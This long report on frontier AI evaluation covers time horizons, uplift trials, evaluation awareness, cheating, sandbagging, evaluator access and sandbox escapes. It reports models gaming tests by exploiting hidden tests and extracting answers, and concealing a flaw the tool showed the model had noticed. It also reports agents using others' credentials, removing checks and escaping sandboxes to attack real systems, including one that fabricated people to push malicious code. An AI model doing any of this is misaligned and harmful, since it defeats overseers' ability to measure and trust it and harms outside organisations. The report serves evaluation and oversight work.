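In January 2026, METR (2026) announced that it had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even fewer take 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

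The uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose, for example, that the ten longest tasks in a suite each take a person 16 hours, and a model completes seven of them. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds at that length. The odds here are seven to three, so the horizon is about 37 hours. But the standard error of a 70 per cent score on ten tasks is about 14 percentage points, and scores one standard error lower and higher would give horizons of about 20 and 87 hours. If the model completed all ten, the tasks would set no upper limit on the horizon.

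Adding longer tasks takes a lot of labour, because skilled people have to do the tasks to find out how long they take. A 40-hour task occupies one person for a working week. Evaluators should time several people on each task, since one may be unusually quick and another may get stuck. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Sixty people could do it in a week, if the evaluator could find that many who were qualified and available.

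Unlike an uplift trial, all of this can happen before a new model arrives, but keeping up with the models is difficult. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. At the slower rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to a 40-hour working week in about nine months and to a full working month in about two years, when each new human baseline would take somebody a month to produce.

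Evaluators can instead ask experts to estimate how long people would need. UK AISI's figure of 20 hours for its cyber range "The Last Ones" is an estimate of this kind. Estimating is much faster than timing people, but any error carries over into the result. If people actually need only 10 hours for tasks that experts put at 20, a horizon based on those tasks will be twice as long as it should be.

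The model's own attempts also become expensive. Axios reports that the computing needed for larger tests is making accurate measures of cyber skill prohibitively expensive to build. UK AISI's long cyber runs cost at least 20 cents per million tokens, and a week-long task can take billions of tokens. Even at one billion tokens per run, five attempts at each of 50 tasks would cost at least $50,000 and, at a cap of 1 million tokens a minute, take about 174 days. A large laboratory could afford this, but an outside evaluator would need a much higher cap to finish before the model came out.

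### Linking slow studies to quick tests

If a slow study can't fit between the end of a model's training and its release, evaluators can run such studies periodically and use quick tests in between. A METR author proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, and more often later. The Frontier Model Forum also favours periodic trials and would apply the findings to representative models.

Evaluators would also run quick tests on the models used in each trial. After several trials, they could see which test scores went with greater uplift, meaning improvement in what people achieved. They would then run the quick tests on each new model and predict its uplift from the scores, without waiting for another trial. They would check the prediction in the next trial, which would add another point to the comparison.

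This could save a lot of time, but a few trials would give only a rough prediction. Suppose a model that scores 40 on a quick test produces no uplift in its trial, and a later one that scores 55 raises the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. A straight line through these results predicts that a model scoring 70 would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points. If each trial had 138 people per group, chance alone would give that prediction a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to 23 points. The developer couldn't tell whether the new model was harmless or would enable one in five novices to succeed when they would otherwise have failed.

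The METR author limits the proposal to releases that can be meaningfully reversed, so that the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a trial finds more uplift than the quick tests predicted. That excludes open-weight models. The plan also fails if a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

### Why the link may break

Evaluators would always estimate the link from older models and apply it to newer ones. The 2025 trial shows how this could go wrong. Many people expected more uplift than the trial found because models had already outscored most experts on virology questions.

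How people use the models is part of the reason. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test of 22 per cent for experts, 28 per cent for novices with AI, and 55 to 61 per cent for recent models alone. Novices were getting much less from AI than it could provide. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If people learn to use AI better, or a developer builds a tool that watches and corrects their work, uplift could rise even if the model's score on the quick test stays the same.

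A small improvement in a model can also remove an obstacle that stopped many people. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

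Models had often given bad advice on these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped better with poorly written prompts. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But it shows how better advice could roughly double success at one task without improving people's manual skills.

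The link could also overestimate uplift. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Once models reliably give people the right plan, higher scores on a planning test may mean little extra uplift, because the remaining obstacle is mostly practical skill.

Between trials, evaluators can usefully check a new model by asking it the questions that participants in an earlier trial asked an old one, then having specialists mark the answers. This takes far less time than repeating the trial and shows which known mistakes have disappeared. It can't show how people would have acted on the better answers or what they would have asked next.

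Evaluators should therefore decide in advance when to stop relying on a link. One sensible rule would be to stop when a new model scores higher than every model in the last trial, or helps people in a new way, such as by watching them work. The developer could strengthen the safeguards, then use the next trial to check whether they were necessary. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google similarly added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. METR's author recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

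A link based on novices is also weak evidence about skilled attackers. Experts can spot bad advice and ask better questions, so the same model might help them more, or help with different steps. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams now, because these trials will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is to design something new.

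## Can a fast result be trusted if the model notices the test, cheats or holds back?

Predicting uplift from quick tests works only if the quick scores are sound. A pipeline can finish a thousand runs overnight and still give a misleading score, because a model may not behave in a test as it would elsewhere. Three problems can cause this:

- **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can push a result in either direction, depending on what the model then does.
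- **Cheating** means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules. It makes the model look more capable if the evaluator counts the run as a success. Counting it as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, since it might also have managed the task honestly.
- **Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

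Software can flag possible cases, but people still have to work out what happened and how far it changed the score.

A test of misuse capability measures what a model could do for an attacker, so the score is still valid if the model recognises the test but tries just as hard. Awareness matters more in tests of the model's own conduct, such as whether it would sabotage safety research, because a model that behaves well only when watched would pass. Tests of safeguards against misuse have the same weakness. A model that refuses a dangerous request because it suspects a test might not refuse a real attacker.

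### How often do models notice?

Evaluators can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, ask it whether a record comes from a test, or inspect its internal states. These methods give very different figures, even for the same model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that UK AISI had the model work as a research agent and checked whether it sabotaged safety research. The model mentioned a possible test in 9.8 per cent of ordinary runs, and in 2.8 per cent of runs that continued from a record of sabotage already under way. UK AISI attributes these low rates mainly to more realistic test environments. But when the model was shown a record of real use alongside an artificial copy, it correctly identified which was which 95 per cent of the time.

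A model's internal states can reveal that it is aware of being tested, even when it doesn't say so. For its recent models, Anthropic has had an investigator review each transcript using tools for interpreting these states, and a judge model score the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs of awareness are connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more in Anthropic's system cards.

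| Model | What the evaluators counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Mentions of a possible test | 2.8% and 9.8% of runs | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Correct choices between a real record and a copy | 95% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 32% of transcripts | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 35% of transcripts | cheema |
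| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 36% of transcripts | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 43% of transcripts | cheema |

The 95 per cent figure measures how well Opus 5 can recognise tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. In that study, 12 models classified 746 records, a little over half of them from tests. Depending on the model, a random test record would be rated as more test-like than a random record of real use 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The newest model did best in each family of closed models. Every model rated records written by Claude models as more like real use, so a careless choice of comparison records can change which model seems most aware of tests.

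Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no measured awareness of being tested to nearly the US level within a few months.

### What awareness does to a result

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic thought the effects were only modest. A simple worst case shows how much the size of the effect could matter. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, then

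true rate of misbehaviour = observed rate / (1 − share of runs recognised)

Suppose evaluators see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of runs, and the model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a run as a test. The true rate is about 1.8 per cent if the model recognises 43 per cent of the runs as tests, and 20 per cent if it recognises 95 per cent.

The average share may also understate the share in the most extreme scenarios, which evaluators use to look for the most serious misbehaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, clear mentions of testing appeared mainly in those scenarios and in ones that hinted at a test.

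Noticing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

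The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match the test cases with real ones, but their results show that evaluators can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves better under test.

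Apollo Research decided against giving a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of this difficulty. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes Apollo's statement that its preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment. But the model showed so much awareness of the tests that Apollo did not think the result was good evidence. Apollo could probably have repeated its existing tests quickly, but that would not have solved the problem because the model recognised them, and Apollo expected suitable new experiments to take too long.

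Counting only how often Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested would have been misleading. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model did better than Opus 4.5 on this measure. But other analysis, by Anthropic and outsiders, suggested that the model could often recognise a test without saying so. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

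### Are reused tests easier to recognise?

Pipelines save time by running the same tasks on every model, which would be a serious drawback if models learned to recognise those tasks. There is good reason to expect this, since published tasks can end up in training data, and reused environments keep the same artificial details, such as made-up data or tools whose replies contradict one another.

OpenAI thinks models can recognise the patterns in repeated tests and adjust their answers to get the highest score, according to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, РБК-Украина's news report on a post the company published in December 2026. Infobae's account of the same post adds that an environment may seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next.

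There is less evidence that reuse itself is the cause. Li and colleagues found that three leading models classified a selection of common benchmarks as tests more than 83 per cent of the time on average. But a model can recognise a test question by its style without having seen it before. To measure the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to compare old, published tasks with new, secret ones of the same kind.

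UK AISI's results suggest that better models are at least part of the explanation. In its earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did little better than chance at telling its coding scenarios from real use. In later tests, which used a different format with pairs of records and more effective prompts, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was right 72 per cent of the time, and three months later Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time. Evaluators should therefore check whether each new model recognises their scenarios, even if the previous one didn't.

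### One set of runs, three results

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a result. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons from the same runs:

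| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR usually gives a model no credit for a task on which it cheated, even if it could have completed the task honestly, so the result may be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR left those runs out, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval around its estimate became very wide.

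Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, as assumed earlier, the model's horizon is about 7 hours when the cheating runs count as failures, 24 hours when the evaluator leaves them out and 64 hours when they count as successes.

METR's software could carry out the runs automatically, but people had to decide what counted as cheating and how to score it. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI ability. It concluded that GPT-5.6 was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while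 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A developer with a threshold between those figures could not have used the automatic result to decide whether the model had crossed it.

METR thinks its prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore fix the tasks, clarify the rules and run the tests again. A pipeline makes the new runs quick, but someone has to find and fix each loophole first.

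In misuse tests, evaluators also need to judge whether a shortcut that breaks the test's rules would be useful to a real attacker. Finding the expected answer in the scoring software would not help someone attack a real company, but getting into the target network by a route the test's designers overlooked could show real hacking ability. An evaluator who automatically counted both as failures would miss that ability.

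### Cheating rates vary with the test

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the AI testing company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that rarely cheats on one test will rarely cheat on another.

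Knowing that it is being tested can also change how often a model cheats. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a test that a model easily recognises could make it look far more honest than it would be in ordinary work.

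In other cases, noticing the test has led models to cheat. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test and then worked to get the answers directly. This makes the score on an ability test too high, and the evaluator again has to read the record of the run to discover it.

### Can evaluators tell when a model holds back?

Experiments have shown that language models can strategically underperform on tests, though password-locked models, which are trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password, are an artificial example. It is much harder to show that a deployed model holds back when nobody has told or trained it to. GPT-5.3-Codex reportedly underperformed on purpose occasionally in tests, but there seems to be little evidence that this has seriously distorted a published misuse assessment.

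Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 850 transcripts from its assessment of Opus 5. Of these, 500 came from biological and chemical tests of a version without safeguards, 200 from cyber tests of the final model and 150 from tests of AI research on a nearly final version. An automated grader scored 18 transcripts above the lowest level of concern. In 16 of them, the model found a way to gain extra points but decided that using it would be gaming the test. The other two contained an odd omission or inconsistency in a biology task. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

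This is reassuring, but the audit examined only transcripts, and Anthropic describes it as lightweight. If a model held back by giving plausible wrong answers, the grader might find nothing suspicious in the transcript.

Further training is a more direct test, because it may recover an ability that the model isn't showing. It worked well on password-locked models, but a model that resists training may be harder to unlock. A higher score after training doesn't prove sandbagging, because the original prompts may have been poor. The reason hardly matters for a misuse assessment, because if a little training brings out a dangerous ability, an attacker who can train the model could bring it out too.

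Inspecting a model's internal states might reveal a reason for poor performance that the model doesn't state. Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns the numbers inside a model at each token into a short text description. In one case, Opus 5 noticed while auditing expenses that two rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and point out the overlap. The tool's descriptions of the same moment included the thought that a grader probably wouldn't care, although the task hadn't mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

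The example shows that visible reasoning can leave out something important, but not how reliably the tool would detect sandbagging. Anthropic mostly ran the tool on an early version of the model and on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged. To estimate how many cases it misses, researchers would have to test it on models they know are holding back.

### Which checks can evaluators prepare?

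| Check | Ready beforehand | Has to wait for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript review | Scanner, rules on cheating, examples already marked by people | Reading flagged runs and a sample of the others |
| Realistic environments | Scenarios based on real use | Checking whether the model recognises them |
| Reasoning text | Agreement with the developer | Comparing the reasoning with the model's actions |
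| Internal states | Software, test cases with known answers | Connecting the software to the model, interpreting the results |
| Comparison with real use | Logging, privacy rules, a way to match cases | Records of the model in use |

Automated transcript review saves the most reading, but its error rates are only partly known. About half of the flags in METR's screening of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were wrong. False flags take some extra time to read, but a missed case could change the result. Suppose staff had read 30 of the 358 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and found no cheating. At 95 per cent confidence, up to about 34 of the 358 could still have involved cheating, more than twice the 14 cases that METR confirmed. To be confident that no more than 14 did, staff would have to read about 75 runs without finding a case, which would take one person about a week at half an hour per run.

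Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially when they hurry. peralice skimmed runs of Fable 5.2 that a grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code. A reviewer who trusts the model's summary can therefore overrule a correct flag.

Evaluators can build realistic environments in advance. If a test runs on Inspect, Li and colleagues' software can check how easily it can be recognised as a test. But even a scenario based on real conversations can contain unrealistic tool replies that a model notices, so evaluators need to keep improving their scenarios and sometimes replace them.

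Evaluators can quickly search a model's reasoning text once the developer agrees to provide it. The text is most useful if the developer hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look good. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this with GPT-5.6 Sol, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

Comparing test results with real use is the most direct way to check whether they carry over, but it comes late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. A developer can learn a good deal from this kind of trial before a public release, but it is less useful for rare misuse, because the company's own staff are unlikely to attempt a biological attack.

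OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. As РБК-Украина notes, these audits don't show how often this behaviour occurs in real use, so they can't replace the comparison.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

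## What can stop a prepared evaluator from starting?

An evaluator with a finished test suite still needs access to the model and a safe place to run the tests. By September 2026, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. UK AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests because agents in one of them had acted against real people and organisations.

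### What access has to include

A serious assessment needs more than an ordinary account. The model has to stay the same throughout, or the evaluator may need to repeat its tests, as METR learned with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The rate limit has to be high enough for the runs to finish in time. The evaluator usually needs a version without refusals to find out what the model could do for an attacker. It also needs information to interpret the results. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, for example, its system prompt may show whether it lacked the knowledge or was following an instruction.

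Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internal data, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of the model's internal states, and any kind of fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

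They count access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests as black-box access, so a developer can provide it without revealing how the model works inside. Fine-tuning requires at least grey-box access.

Deeper access can also save time. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers could ask the question 100 times and still estimate that rate with a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the probability of each answer from one request. The saving is smaller for models that reason before they answer, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning the model has just written.

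Developers have good reasons to be careful, though. A dishonest evaluator could use a refusal-free model for a real attack, and a leaked report on a filter's weaknesses would help criminals. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. A study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that the security risks of giving outsiders access are poorly mapped and not covered by adequate standards, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

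Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator does, and testing on the developer's premises. Agreeing to a common standard leaves less to negotiate each time.

### Twenty business days

The EU's code of practice, which applies to developers that sign it, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means. According to Charnock and colleagues, it does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

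Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to NPR, AEF-1 also states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

The words "most" and "often" let a developer allow less time without clearly breaking either norm. Allowing less time is reasonable for a small update, but GPT-6 Astra was a major release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit. SecureBio then received only four, a fifth of the time in the standard. This is public because evaluators that follow AEF-1 disclose the conditions they worked under.

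Evaluators may also hear about a model late. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, but doesn't require it.

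### Who tests first?

In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

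The US government began to ask for earlier access that summer. An executive order of 2 June called for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* notes that the order expressly says this isn't a permit system. The White House kept the details of its testing framework private. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers some justification for this, since knowing early what a model can do in a cyberattack is strategically valuable. But the secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether the tests are good.

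On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving UK AISI access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

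Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold back their new models until US authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also covered the request. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy could be consistent with UK AISI's early access to Astra if American officials had seen the model first.

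The request didn't last long. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report, but neither the developers nor Trump's representatives had responded to requests for comment. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. He was confident about this testing, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

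The reported reversal came less than six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. In that time, Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Even an excellent test suite would not have helped UK AISI assess a model it couldn't use.

Even if UK AISI always got access in the end, going second would add delay. If the US government used its full 30 days and UK AISI then took 20 business days (28 calendar days), the two assessments would take 58 days. If both worked at the same time, they would need only 30. The two countries' institutes have done this before, jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

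CAISSI, the American testing centre, may also be too small to test every model first. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and no permanent head. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, so evaluators who tested a model after it might have to repeat its work.

### Agreements made in advance

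Evaluators can reduce delays by agreeing on access with developers before a particular model is under discussion. By May 2026 the US centre had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Mandatory AI screening proposed as prerequisite for lucrative US contracts* (2026). UK AISI has similar arrangements with the major developers. These agreements settle many practical questions in advance, but they didn't guarantee UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

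A legal requirement would be more dependable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring large developers to pass a government review of their models' cyber and weapons abilities to be eligible for federal contracts. This would give developers a strong reason to cooperate with American testers, but it wouldn't help UK AISI or independent organisations unless the government shared its access with them.

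Another solution is to place evaluators inside the company. In September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would have access similar to that of its own employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the people who built them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

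Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. That gives them about 100 person-weeks of work, compared with six in a one-week access window. They can also learn how the company's software works and start studying a model before its final version exists. A permanent team like this at OpenAI could avoid much of the waiting for accounts, documents and answers that slows an outside assessment.

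However, these first agreements mainly concern alignment and safeguards, such as whether a model could secretly work against its developer. They don't replace tests of what a model could help a hacker or bioterrorist do, though the same arrangement could work for those tests.

The evaluators also accept limits on what they can publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

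Embedded evaluators may also have other interests in the company. NPR notes that Accenture works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but acknowledges that its need for access gives it a reason to stay on friendly terms with them. So it seems wise to also have some evaluators outside the company, even if they work more slowly.

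### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, evaluators can test it for as long as they like, fine-tune it and examine its internal states. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this is white-box access, though evaluators may know little about the model's training data.

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI posted a preliminary assessment, conducted jointly with CAISI, of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

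That result fits a pattern that helps evaluators prepare. Earlier the same month, UK AISI reported that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A test built for a new closed model will therefore often be ready before an open model reaches the same level. But the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, and evaluators will have less warning if it keeps shrinking.

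The drawback is that a test started on release day can't influence the decision to release. To inform that decision, evaluators of open-weight models need early access as much as evaluators of closed models do.

### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that agents had escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments), or that the isolation had never worked.

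The most serious failure of isolation was at OpenAI. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from their sandbox during a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a commentary in SC Media, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy that supplied software packages to the test computers. OpenAI had left this connection open so that agents could get the software they needed.

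Other cases involved simpler mistakes. In a test that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model was told it had no internet access, but it did. The target's made-up name also happened to match that of a real website, which the model attacked as part of the exercise. Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in a single test scenario.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems from third-party test environments. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package reached 15 systems before it was removed, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Two of the organisations learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them.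 InfoCom also reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident in August, and that Kimi K3 bypassed restrictions in a sandbox based on UK AISI's framework and copied test answers from the internet.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a rehearsal of 1,000 runs would have only a 2 per cent chance of revealing the problem. The rate was probably much higher in the faulty environments, but there are better ways to find this kind of mistake. An engineer can check in a few minutes whether a supposedly isolated computer can open a public website, although finding an unknown flaw like the one at OpenAI is much harder.

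UK AISI's own incident was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could find and use tools as a real attacker would. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran a challenge 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

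AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. But the runs had started three days earlier, so some of the activity could have gone unnoticed for much longer than that hour.

The incident could also have distorted the test results. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and reused login details it had left behind. If one agent can help the next, the runs are no longer independent, and ten successes may be little more evidence than one. Wiping the test computers after each run doesn't prevent this if agents can leave messages on a public website.

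### Two months without the most dangerous tests

These incidents led three organisations to stop some of their work:

| Organisation | What it paused | What resumed | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | External cyber tests | External cyber tests, by 1 September | About a month |
| UK AISI | Highest-risk cyber tests | Most testing, by 1 October | About two months |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Training and internal use, on 1 October | Less than a month |

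Anthropic had already paused the affected tests when it disclosed the three break-ins, The Indian Express reported. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic restarted the tests with strict new safeguards. OpenAI's halt followed a separate incident in September, when a research model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company then barred internet access during frontier model training.

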